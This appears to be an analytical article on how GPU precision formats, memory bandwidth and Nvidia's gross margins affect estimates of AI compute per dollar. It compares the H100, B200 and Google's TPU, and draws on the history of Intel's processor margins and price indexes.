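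Nvidia's newest chip suggests that designers can still speed up low-precision operations more than 16-bit ones without reducing the number of bits further. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits now raises the speed 4.4-fold instead of the usual twofold. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out formats below 16 bits, reasoning that their speeds follow the 16-bit trend, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, from Tom's Hardware, gives Nvidia's headline number for Rubin as 50,000 trillion, which is the sparse 4-bit rate. That is about 50 times the H100's dense 16-bit peak, whereas Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is only four times the H100's.

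### Counting bits

Epoch AI's bit-operations measure avoids some of these problems, because it gives the same result for all three dense rates of the H100's tensor cores:

495 × 32 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second

American export regulations use the same product, which they call Total Processing Performance, to decide which chips companies may sell to China. The regulations take the highest value a chip reaches in any format and ignore sparsity. The original threshold was 4,800 trillion, less than a third of the H100's score.

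This measure weights each operation by its number of bits. Two 8-bit operations therefore count as much as one 16-bit operation, and a developer's switch from 16 to 8 bits doesn't register as a gain, even if the work gets done faster. This affects comparisons between hardware generations. At 2023 prices, the H100 offered 27% more bit-operations per dollar than the A100. But a developer who used 16 bits on the A100 and could use 8 bits on the H100 with equally good results would have gained about 150% in operations per dollar.

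A chip's score also depends on its best format, which some buyers don't use. On most chips this makes little difference, because halving the bits doubles the speed. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 56% higher at 4 bits. If the closely related GB300 has the same ratio of speeds, its performance per dollar falls from 2.3 times the H100's to about 1.5 times for buyers who work at 8 bits.

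The GB300 received more than half of the spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, so scoring it at 8 bits would lower that quarter's average by about a fifth. Growth between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025 would then be about 30% a year instead of 40%.

### When is a low-precision operation worth as much?

An operation has no value apart from the result it helps to produce. A fair comparison therefore asks how much work each format needs to produce an equally good model or answer:

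gain from a narrower format = increase in speed × (operations needed before ÷ operations needed after)

Suppose 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit but needs 10% more operations for the same result. The gain is then a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. Counting plain operations assumes no extra work and gives a gain of 2. Counting bit-operations in effect assumes that the 8-bit version needs twice as many operations, which gives a gain of 1. The right figure usually lies between these two, but it can fall below 1 if the format is too coarse.

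How useful an operation is for running a finished model depends only partly on its number of bits. According to Qin, rounding errors roughly double with each bit removed, but they also depend on how a format scales its numbers. Of the two 4-bit formats in Qin's study, MXFP4 shares one scale among 32 numbers and restricts it to powers of two, while NVFP4 shares a finer scale among 16. Qin's comparisons imply that, for one part of the Llama model, the errors with MXFP4 were about 1.6 times as large as with NVFP4, but operations in the two formats would count equally in a total of 4-bit operations.

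Small average errors don't guarantee an equally good model either. Qin found that a few layers can determine the whole model's quality, and that the method with the smaller error in one part of the model often did worse on complete tasks. Tests of a low-precision model should therefore cover the tasks its users care about, including reasoning, because a text-prediction test may miss part of the damage.

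Training needs more precision because it changes the weights in many small steps, and a coarse format can round those steps away, so developers keep some of the work at higher precision. On the H100, Nvidia's software chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer, and the tensor cores add up the products of 8-bit numbers at 16 or 32 bits. If 80% of the operations run at 8 bits and twice the speed, and the rest stay at 16 bits, the whole job runs 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2) = 1.67 times as fast.

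The H100's 8-bit peak is 6.3 times the A100's 16-bit peak, but Nvidia projects that the H100 trains GPT-3, a language model from 2020, only up to four times as fast as the A100. The other obstacles to peak speed, described below, could also account for part of the shortfall.

Counting 4-bit training operations would change the estimate even more. Nvidia gives Rubin a separate 4-bit rating for training, 8.75 times its 16-bit peak. A developer who can train an equally good model at 4 bits could get almost nine times as much useful computation per dollar as one who needs 16 bits. The rating doesn't show whether the models would be equally good. Until developers have compared finished models for their own kind of training, a cautious forecast would use the 8-bit or 16-bit rate and treat the 4-bit rate as an upper limit.

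### Peak and achieved speed

Even for dense arithmetic in the right format, the peak is a theoretical maximum. Nvidia calculates it at the boost clock speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the chip can sustain this speed only briefly before it exceeds its power and heat limits. *Peak FLOPS* gives the example of the A100, whose clock peaks at 1,410 million ticks per second. Nvidia used a sustained 1,305 million to rate it for Linpack, the test that ranks supercomputers. The lower clock speed alone reduces the maximum performance by 7%.

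Linpack consists mostly of large, dense matrix calculations, which suit GPUs well. On Linpack, supercomputers with H100 or H200 chips achieve 55 to 59 trillion 64-bit operations per second per GPU, or 82% to 88% of the chip's 64-bit peak. AI workloads interrupt their matrix calculations more often. Between matrix multiplications, for example, a language model has to calculate softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Tensor cores can't do this, so separate circuits do. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has repeatedly sped up these circuits to keep them from slowing the rest of the chip.

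The assumed utilisation of 40% is therefore well below what the hardware can achieve on favourable problems. It also has to be a percentage of the same peak speed that it is multiplied by. An H100 that performs 396 trillion operations per second reaches 40% of its dense 16-bit peak but 20% of its sparse one. Multiplying the sparse peak by 40% would give twice as many operations as the chip performs.

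### The memory limit

For some workloads the speed of memory matters more than the speed of arithmetic. A chip's speed therefore has two upper limits:

achieved FLOP/s ≤ the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bytes read per second × operations per byte)

A language model that writes text for one user reads essentially all its weights from memory for each new word or part of a word. At 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. The H100's memory therefore limits it to 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. If the chip serves 100 users together, it can use each weight 100 times per read, and the limit rises to 34%. In practice the limit is lower, because the chip also has to read the stored text of each user's conversation.

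Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes read per second, has improved slowly relative to price. Among Nvidia's top chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar grew by 5.6% a year, compared with about 38% for 16-bit speed per dollar. At those rates, bandwidth per dollar grows by a factor of 1.7 over ten years, and 16-bit speed per dollar by a factor of 25. Bandwidth itself grew by almost 30% a year, largely because of high-bandwidth memory, but launch prices rose by 23% a year and cancelled most of the gain. Because the price covers the whole chip, the 5.6% reflects how much bandwidth a buyer of top GPUs gets per dollar, not the price of memory alone.

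Narrower formats ease the bandwidth limit because the chip can read twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. But Nvidia has increased low-precision speed faster than bandwidth. To keep its tensor cores busy at 8 bits, a Rubin GPU needs about 910 operations per byte, compared with the H100's 590. At 16 bits it needs about 208, fewer than the H100's 295. Training and reading long prompts can often reach these ratios because they process many tokens at once. For a service that answers a few users at a time, bandwidth per dollar is a better guide to costs than any of the peak rates.

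## How much of a GPU's price is margin?

Nvidia's B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays about $6,400 to have one made. At a price of $35,000, the gross margin is:

(35,000 − 6,400) ÷ 35,000 ≈ 82%

The buyer pays about 5.5 times the production cost. Nvidia doesn't publish the cost of individual chips, so Epoch AI estimated it part by part.

### The parts of a B200

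| Component | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | $14 to $17 per gigabyte |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 65% to 95% of packages work |
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer; 40% to 70% of dies work |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | Remainder of the total |
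| Total | about $6,400 | |

TSMC makes the dies on silicon wafers 12 inches across, each with room for roughly 64 dies of about 800 square millimetres. Epoch AI takes 60% as the most likely yield, the share of dies that work. At that yield, a $17,000 wafer produces about 38 good dies, at about $450 each. The B200 needs two, which together cost about $900, or about $1,300 if the yield is only 40%.

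The memory calculation is simpler. At the central price of $15 per gigabyte, 192 gigabytes cost $2,880.

Packaging is harder to price because TSMC doesn't report what Nvidia pays for it. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging and assigns 70% to 85% of it to CoWoS, the process Nvidia uses. It assumes that Nvidia has 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity and multiplies that share by 1.0 to 1.3 because Nvidia's packages are large and complex. It then divides Nvidia's part of the revenue by 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips. Using the high-cost end of all four ranges gives a packaging cost per chip almost twice as high as using the low-cost ends.

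TSMC can't recover the dies and memory from a package that fails its test, so each working B200 also has to cover part of the cost of the failures:

loss per good chip = (die cost + memory cost) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1)

If the dies and memory cost $3,800, the loss is $200 at a yield of 95% and about $2,000 at 65%. Epoch AI estimates the loss at $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The $1,000 estimate corresponds to a yield of about 79%.

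Epoch AI combines these inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input, adds up the cost of a chip and repeats the process many times. For die yield and memory prices, the central value is the most likely, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end of the range. One draw may combine expensive memory with a high yield, so the errors partly cancel out and the total cost varies less than it would if every input pushed the cost in the same direction.

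If packaging and small parts are fixed at $1,600, a GPU costs about $5,200 to produce under the best values for die yield, memory price and packaging yield, and about $8,700 under the worst. Over the reported range of selling prices, the margin would then be between 71% and 87%, which is high under any of these assumptions. The ratio of price to production cost is less certain and could be from 3.4 to 7.7.

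### Estimates for the H100

Raymond James, an American investment bank, estimated that an H100 cost $3,320 to make. At the reference price of $26,000, that cost implies a margin of 87%. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), also puts the H100's margin above 85%.

Neither figure seems to have a public parts list behind it, but Epoch AI's input prices for the B200 allow a rough check. At those prices, the H100's single die would cost about $450 and its 80 gigabytes of memory would cost $1,200, or $15 per gigabyte. That leaves about $1,700 of the $3,320 for packaging, losses and small parts, compared with $2,600 for the same items in the larger and more complicated B200. The Raymond James estimate is therefore plausible, but the check is too crude to distinguish it from $4,000, which would also give a margin of about 85%.

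All these estimates depend on contract prices that Nvidia and its suppliers keep private. Epoch AI relies on press reports, analysts' estimates, teardowns and company disclosures. Analysts who use the same reports can agree and still be wrong. The five-point difference between the H100's margin and the B200's could easily come from the methods alone.

Nvidia's accounts put a ceiling on its cost per chip. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives a total cost of revenue of $62.5 billion for the year to January 2026, which covers everything the company sold. If Nvidia shipped 4.5 million Blackwell chips that year, the low end of Epoch AI's assumption, they cost at most about $14,000 each on average. Even at that cost, the margin on a $35,000 chip would be 60%. At $6,400 each, the chips would account for a little under half of the $62.5 billion, which leaves room for the servers, networking equipment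 and other products Nvidia also sold.

### Why the company-wide margin is lower

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, about seven percentage points below the estimate for the B200 alone. The table shows the company's recent results. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production costs and operating expenses. Operating expenses are mostly research, plus sales and administration.

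| Period | Revenue, billions | Gross margin | Operating expenses, billions | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 | 75.0% | $16.4 | 62.4% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 | 71.1% | $23.1 | 60.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 | 73.4% | $5.8 | 63.2% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 | 75.0% | $8.4 | 66.2% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 | 74.8% | $9.2 | 66.9% |

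A likely explanation for the gap is that Nvidia now sells most of its AI chips as part of larger systems. One Blackwell system, for example, connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a liquid-cooled rack. Epoch AI expects the added equipment to carry lower margins than the GPUs. Products for gamers and designers can't explain much of the gap, because data centres provided 93% of revenue in the latest quarter.

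Selling lower-margin equipment with a chip reduces Nvidia's average margin. Suppose Nvidia sells a B200 that costs $6,400 to make for $35,000, along with $10,000 of other equipment that costs $5,000 to make. The sale brings in $45,000 and costs Nvidia $11,400, so the margin is 74.7%, compared with 82% on the chip alone.

Nvidia gives a similar explanation for the fall from 75.0% to 71.1% in the year to January 2026. The *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report attributes the fall to the change from smaller Hopper systems, built around chips of the H100's generation, to complete data-centre systems with Blackwell chips. It also mentions a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts that Nvidia could no longer use after the American government restricted exports to China.

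Most of the fall in margin probably came from the move to complete systems. The charge was equal to 2.1% of revenue, more than half the size of the fall, but Nvidia had large write-downs in the previous year too. After counting later sales of written-down stock, write-downs lowered the margin by 2.3 points in the year to January 2025 and by 2.6 points in the year to January 2026, a difference of only 0.3 points.

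The chip-level margin fits compute-per-dollar estimates that use the price of a GPU alone, and the company-wide margin is a better guide for those that use the price of a complete system. Buyers pay four times the cost at the company-wide margin and 5.5 times at the chip-level margin.

### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in the next year.

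Nvidia didn't pass these costs on immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Kress, by November also the interim chief executive, said the company was absorbing some of the costs to honour orders already accepted. New prices would take effect in the following fiscal year, when Nvidia expects a margin of 72% to 73%. This fits the annual report, where Nvidia says its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in cost.

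If Nvidia's margin falls from 74.8% to 71.5%, production costs rise from 25.2% to 28.5% of revenue. At unchanged selling prices, that means costs rise by about 13%. To restore the old margin, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by the same 13%, which is more in dollars than the added cost.

Customers with existing orders therefore get the same compute per dollar, even though Nvidia earns less on each sale. When the new prices take effect, compute per dollar for the same chip will fall and the margin will recover slightly. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how large the increases will be or which products they will affect.

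### Does the margin pay for research?

Chip makers need some margin to pay for research, because production cost leaves out the work of designing the chip. This is a common defence of high margins, but research accounts for only a small part of Nvidia's. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion, or 7.9% of revenue. Subtracting them from the gross margin leaves an operating margin of about 67%.

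In the year to January 2026, Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development, or 8.6% of revenue, and $4.6 billion on sales and administration. If its prices in the latest quarter had covered only production and operating expenses, customers would have paid about one third as much and got three times as much compute per dollar. If prices had covered only production costs, they would have got four times as much.

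A chip takes years to develop, so comparing one quarter's research spending with the same quarter's sales could be misleading. It is fairer to compare sales with the earlier spending, which makes research look even smaller because Nvidia has grown so fast that it was spending much less when it developed its current chips. Its operating expenses for the two years to January 2026 were $39.5 billion in total, less than half of its gross profit of about $87 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

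Compensation for risk is a better justification, because Nvidia orders parts long before it knows what it can sell. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, about five times its operating income for that quarter. If demand collapsed and Nvidia lost a fifth of that sum, the loss would equal about all of that quarter's operating income. The H20 charge was a small example of this kind of loss. Investors could reasonably expect a profit well above zero for taking this risk, but the risk alone seems unlikely to justify an operating margin of 67% while demand exceeds supply.

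### Margins inside production cost

What Nvidia counts as a cost includes its suppliers' profits. In the B200 estimate, the $17,000 for a wafer is the price TSMC charges, and the $15 per gigabyte is the price the memory makers charge. Both prices include a gross margin, so the cost of making the parts is lower than $6,400:

suppliers' own cost = sum of (component price × (1 − supplier's gross margin))

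After allowing for failed packages, roughly $3,700 of the B200's production cost goes to memory makers and $2,200 to TSMC. If each had a gross margin of 50%, their combined costs would be about $2,950. Adding the $500 of small parts gives $3,450, about one tenth of the B200's selling price. With supplier margins of 40%, the total would be about $4,000, and with margins of 60%, about $2,900.

The price Google pays for its TPU v6e also includes suppliers' margins. Epoch AI's estimates of the chip's procurement and production costs imply a margin of 54% to 61% for Broadcom, and what Broadcom pays TSMC and the memory makers includes their margins too.

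TSMC's costs include the profits of the companies that sell it machines and materials, so excluding those profits as well would lower the cost estimate further. Some profit along the chain is necessary, because a manufacturer has to finance factories before it can make any wafers, and without a margin it would have little reason to build the next one. The lowest price at which companies would keep making chips is therefore above the sum of their immediate costs, but the accounts don't show by how much.

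Profit can also shift between companies in the supply chain without changing the price of the chip. Suppose memory makers charge $1,000 more for the memory in a B200, their own costs stay the same, and Nvidia keeps its price at $35,000. Nvidia's gross margin falls by almost three percentage points, and the memory makers gain the $1,000 of profit per chip that Nvidia loses. The fall in gross margin that Nvidia forecast for early 2027 is probably at least partly a transfer of this kind, because Kress attributed it to higher memory prices and linked those prices to demand from AI companies.

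Anyone who claims that AI chips could be several times cheaper should therefore specify whose profit would disappear. Competition with Nvidia could reduce the 82%, but it wouldn't reduce what TSMC and the memory makers charge. Those suppliers might even be able to charge more if a price war led chip designers to order more chips.

### Why buyers pay

Customers pay these margins because a cheaper chip can cost more to use or be unavailable in the quantities they need. Nvidia's account of its advantages is a sales pitch, but some of its claims are specific enough to examine.

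Switching from Nvidia to other chips is costly because developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those programs have to be adapted and retuned. In the August call, Huang also argued that customers can use the same Nvidia system to prepare data, train a model and run it, and that every cloud offers it. An owner with spare capacity can therefore find other uses or tenants for it, which makes the purchase less risky and easier to finance. A chip that one cloud company designed for its own services has fewer other uses.

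Networking matters because large AI models need many chips working together. Nvidia sells both the links inside a rack, called NVLink, and the equipment that connects racks. Its data-centre networking revenue grew 142% in the year to January 2026, compared with 59% for computing. A rival needs more than a fast chip to replace Nvidia's combined system, and many customers lack the skills to combine parts from different companies.

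Nvidia has also reserved much of the industry's supply. Its purchase commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts lasting several years. It has an estimated 63% to 70% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. A rival with an equally good chip would still need memory and packaging, and in a shortage, customers that need computing power quickly may have no alternative to Nvidia.

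Nvidia also uses its money to help customers buy. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories and guarantees some companies' data-centre contracts. In a newer kind of agreement, it promises a cloud company a minimum income and takes part of the rental revenue above that minimum. Kress said Nvidia "get[s] paid twice" this way, for the hardware and for its use. The invoice price is therefore a less reliable measure of what a buyer pays, because a company that gets cheaper finance through Nvidia in effect pays less, and one that shares its revenue may pay more.

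When electricity is scarce, performance per watt may matter more than the price of a chip. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia if the owner installs its Vera Rubin systems. The remaining $20 billion pays for the building, power equipment and other items.

If a rival's chips do half as much work per watt, the owner needs two gigawatts for the same output, and the building and other items cost $40 billion. To keep the total at $60 billion, the rival can charge only $20 billion for all the chips, which is half of Nvidia's price for the same amount of computation. The owner would still have a larger electricity bill. If the owner can't get a second gigawatt, the rival's chips can't match the output at any price.

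The size of Nvidia's efficiency advantage depends on the comparison. Nvidia (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which Blackwell produced ten times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. Kress claimed a further 30-fold gain for Vera Rubin over Blackwell Ultra. These figures compare Nvidia's chips with its own earlier products, so they explain why customers upgrade but not why they choose Nvidia over a competitor. In 2024, Patel and colleagues judged that Nvidia's advantage in performance and total cost held against AMD, Intel and the cloud companies' own chips, except Google's TPU.

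That exception matters because the largest customers are the most able to develop alternatives. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, and several of them design their own accelerators. Smaller cloud companies, industrial companies and other buyers spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This second group is growing fastest and has the least bargaining power, because few of its members could design a chip.

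In November an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, Kress avoided a direct answer. If Nvidia has to cut prices, the large cloud companies will probably get the discounts first, because they can credibly threaten to use their own chips.

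## Do margins distort the trend or only its level?

A constant margin lowers compute per dollar but doesn't change how fast it grows, whereas a changing margin affects both. When margins are as high as Nvidia's, a change of a few percentage points makes a large difference. According to the rough estimates available, more than half of the B200's improvement over the H100 in compute per dollar may come from a narrower margin. Economists found similar effects in Intel's processor prices, for which the data are much better.

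### Growth under a changing margin

The production share of the selling price is one minus the gross margin. Multiplying it by performance per dollar of production cost gives price-performance, so the growth between two years is:

growth in price-performance = growth in performance per dollar of production cost × (1 − later margin) ÷ (1 − earlier margin)

Each growth figure here is a ratio, so 1.3 means an increase of 30%. If the margin is 80% in both years, the last two terms cancel, and price-performance grows as fast as performance per dollar of production cost.

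Suppose performance per dollar of production cost improves by 30% a year for five years. If the margin falls from 80% to 70% over that time, production cost's share of the price rises from 20% to 30%, and performance per dollar of price grows by 41% a year. If the margin rises from 80% to 90%, that growth is only 13% a year. A ten-point fall has less effect when the margin starts lower. A fall from 30% to 20% would raise annual growth only from 30% to about 34%, because production cost's share of the price would rise by one seventh.

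A small change in margin can have a much larger effect on compute per dollar. The H100's compute per dollar rose 15% between 2023 and 2025. If the chip cost $3,320 to make throughout, that gain corresponds to a fall in Nvidia's margin from 88.9% to 87.2%.

A falling margin can raise compute per dollar only by a limited amount. If the margin fell from 80% to zero, compute per dollar would rise fivefold, which adds 17% a year over ten years or 5.5% a year over thirty. Changes in margin can therefore dominate the trend in a short series, such as Epoch AI's three years of data, but they matter much less over several decades.

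### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the B200 at about 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and the version in its eight-chip servers at about 2,250 trillion. The table below combines these speeds with the prices and production costs given earlier.

| | H100 | B200 | B200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,250–2,500 | 2.3–2.5 |
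| Selling price | $26,000 | $35,000 | 1.35 |
| Production cost | $3,320 | $6,400 | 1.93 |
| Production share of the price | 12.8% | 18.3% | 1.43 |
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar of selling price | 38 | 64–71 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar of production cost | 298 | 352–391 | 1.2–1.3 |

The B200 gave buyers 1.7 to 1.9 times as much speed per dollar as the H100, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much per dollar of production cost, because its second die and larger memory make it almost twice as expensive to produce. The remaining factor of 1.43 comes from Nvidia's margin, which fell from 87% on the H100 to 82% on the B200. If Nvidia had kept the H100's margin, the B200 would have sold for about $50,000.

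The comparison is weaker because Raymond James's cost estimate for the H100 and Epoch AI's for the B200 come from different methods. Williams, in *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*, reports that Raymond James also estimated the B200's cost, at more than $6,000. Using $6,000 for the B200 raises the gain per dollar of production cost to between 1.3 and 1.4, and a higher cost would reduce it. Raymond James's two estimates therefore also imply a narrower margin.

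Other plausible production costs and selling prices give quite different results. If the H100 cost $4,000 to make, the margin's contribution falls from 1.43 to 1.19. With the original production costs, the contribution is 1.9 if both chips sold for $30,000, but only 1.06 if the H100 sold for $22,000 and the B200 for $40,000. With those last two prices and the $4,000 production cost, Nvidia's margin would have widened from the H100 to the B200.

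Nvidia's accounts are another reason to doubt a lasting fall in margins. Its company-wide margin was the same in the quarter to July 2026 as in the year to January 2025, before most of the change to Blackwell. The move to complete systems probably lowered the average, and if it did, the margins on some products must have risen. The B200's margin is probably narrower than the H100's, but the estimates aren't good enough to show by how much.

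Nvidia's gross profit per chip rose from about $22,700 to $28,600 on the figures in the table, even though its percentage margin narrowed. Nvidia may have set the price to persuade customers to upgrade, without any pressure from a competitor.

### What Google pays and what Nvidia charges

In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e has a 5.9-fold advantage over the H100 in compute per dollar because the comparison uses Google's procurement cost for the TPU and Nvidia's selling price for the H100. The TPU runs at about 93% of the H100's speed in bit-operations per second, so its entire advantage comes from the lower price.

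Epoch AI mixes the two because it prices each chip at the cost to the main owner of the computing power. This is sensible for estimating what each company gets for its money, but it doesn't show which company makes the more cost-effective chip. Changing the price basis can reverse the ranking, as the table shows.

| Price basis | H100 | TPU v6e | TPU ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at selling price, TPU at procurement cost | 1.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
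| H100 at production cost, TPU at procurement cost | 7.8 | 5.9 | 0.75 |
| Both at production cost | 7.8 | 13–15 | 1.6–1.9 |

(Performance per dollar, with the H100 at $26,000 set to 1.)

With the H100 priced at its production cost of $3,320 and the TPU at Google's procurement cost, the H100 delivers a third more performance per dollar. This comparison favours the H100, because Google's procurement cost includes Broadcom's margin. When both chips are priced at production cost, the TPU leads again, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. This is the fairest of the three comparisons for judging the hardware, though both cost estimates are uncertain and neither includes what the company spends on design.

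Google's chip seems to deliver somewhat less than twice as much per dollar of production cost. The rest of Google's 5.9 advantage in the original comparison comes from paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's. A company that can't design its own chips can get that part of the advantage only if Google or another supplier sells to it at a lower margin.

Epoch AI reports that Google and Broadcom recently began selling TPUs directly to outside customers, though Epoch's data don't yet include those sales. The price would show how much of Google's advantage reaches other buyers. A TPU v6e would match the H100's price-performance if it sold for about $24,100, and that of Nvidia's newer GB300 at about $10,300. At $15,000, for example, it would be better value than an H100 but worse value than a GB300.

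The same problem affects Amazon's Trainium2, which has 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data when priced at Amazon's procurement cost. Customers who rent either company's chips also pay a cloud margin, which the data exclude.

Mixing procurement costs with selling prices could distort the overall trend if the share of spending on in-house chips changed. A rough check suggests that the mixing hasn't raised the growth rate. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, average price-performance grew by 40% a year across all chips in Epoch AI's data and by 46% a year for Nvidia's main models alone. All other chips fell from 31% of spending to 20%, so the average came to depend more on Nvidia's high-margin products. The check is imprecise because the other chips include some that AMD, Huawei and Nvidia sold at ordinary prices.

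### Intel's margins in the 1990s

Intel dominated the market for personal-computer processors in the 1990s much as Nvidia now dominates data-centre GPUs, and its margins were about as high. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) calculates Intel's margin from an industry research firm's estimates of its sales and manufacturing costs. Those costs exclude research and chip design, so the margin is comparable with the gross margins above. It fell from 88.2% of processor revenue in 1993 to 72.8% in 1999, as rivals competed harder and demand for computers was weaker than expected.

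The share of Intel's prices that covered production costs rose from 11.8% to 27.2% over six years. By the margin formula, this alone would have given buyers 2.3 times as much for their money, an extra 15% a year.

Aizcorbe's chip-by-chip analysis found an even larger effect, though improvements in the chips mattered more. Quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 24.4% a quarter. Better chips accounted for 22.3 percentage points of the fall and lower markups for 5.8, while rising cost per chip offset 3.7. Markups contributed the same amount before and after 1995, so they made the whole trend steeper but did not cause the acceleration that economists had noticed in the mid-1990s. A steady fall in margins is hard to detect because it looks just like faster technical progress.

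Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, applied the same kind of algebra to a longer period:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

The table converts the results into annual growth in transistors per dollar. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip. The markup is price divided by operating cost, including research, and equals 1 ÷ (1 − margin).

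| Period | At Intel's selling prices | At Intel's operating cost | Annual change in markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1994 | 43% | 47% | +2.8% |
| 1994–2001 | 62% | 53% | −5.3% |
| 2001–2004 | 21% | 34% | +11.2% |

Progress slowed by two thirds after 2001 when measured by prices, but much less when measured by operating cost. Intel also gave the researchers its production cost per transistor, excluding research, for its most advanced chips. That cost fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, equivalent to 53% more transistors per dollar each year, and the decline did not slow in 2001. The time between new generations of manufacturing technology also stayed at about two years.

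How much the markup contributes depends on where the periods begin and end. Intel's markup was unusually low in 2001, after the technology boom collapsed. When Aizcorbe and colleagues divided the periods at 2000 instead, the swing in markup shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 5, and slower cost reduction became the main explanation for the change in prices. They recommend removing margins from prices before drawing conclusions about technology. Their results also suggest that a forecaster shouldn't start or end a trend in an unusual year for the industry.

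Prices of memory chips, which several companies competed fiercely to sell, varied even more. Competition kept the memory maker Micron's markup lower than Intel's on average, but the markup still rose by 14.5% a year from 1990 to 1995, fell by 14.7% a year until 2001 and then rose by 10.9% a year until 2004.

### When Intel's list prices stopped falling

A price trend can also mislead when recorded prices aren't the ones buyers pay. The US producer price index for processors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. If the later figure were right, price-performance would have doubled only about every 11 years.

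The index used a matched-model method, which follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. Suppose an old chip costs $300 and Intel introduces one that is twice as fast for the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip's price to $150, the index falls by half. If Intel keeps the old chip at $300, the index stays the same, even though $300 now buys twice the performance.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its launch, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may really have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers growing discounts that its price lists didn't show. Byrne and colleagues couldn't tell which, because Intel doesn't publish transaction prices for individual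 chips.

They estimated quality-adjusted prices with a hedonic regression, which compares different chips instead of following each one. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier)

The change in price for a chip of given performance is e^d − 1. The performance scores came from SPEC, which publishes standard computer tests, and covered 177 of Intel's desktop processors. The preferred estimate used only prices from each chip's first year on the market, when hidden discounts were least likely to distort the trend.

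| Annual change in quality-adjusted price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Regression on performance, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Regression on performance, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Regression on technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

If the index correctly measures what buyers want, a fall of 42% a year means that the same money buys 72% more each year. But between 2007 and 2012, b in the regression was about 2.6, so a chip that was twice as fast sold for about six times as much. A gain in speed therefore counts for much more in this index than in FLOP/s per dollar, where twice the speed counts exactly twice as much.

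A simpler calculation is closer to price-performance. Byrne and colleagues report that the tested performance of new chips rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their average launch price fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Dividing performance by price gives growth of about 45% a year. This may be too high, because the sample covers only chips with SPEC scores, and their launch prices fell faster than those of other chips. If launch prices had been flat, growth would have been 29% a year, still well above what the official index implies.

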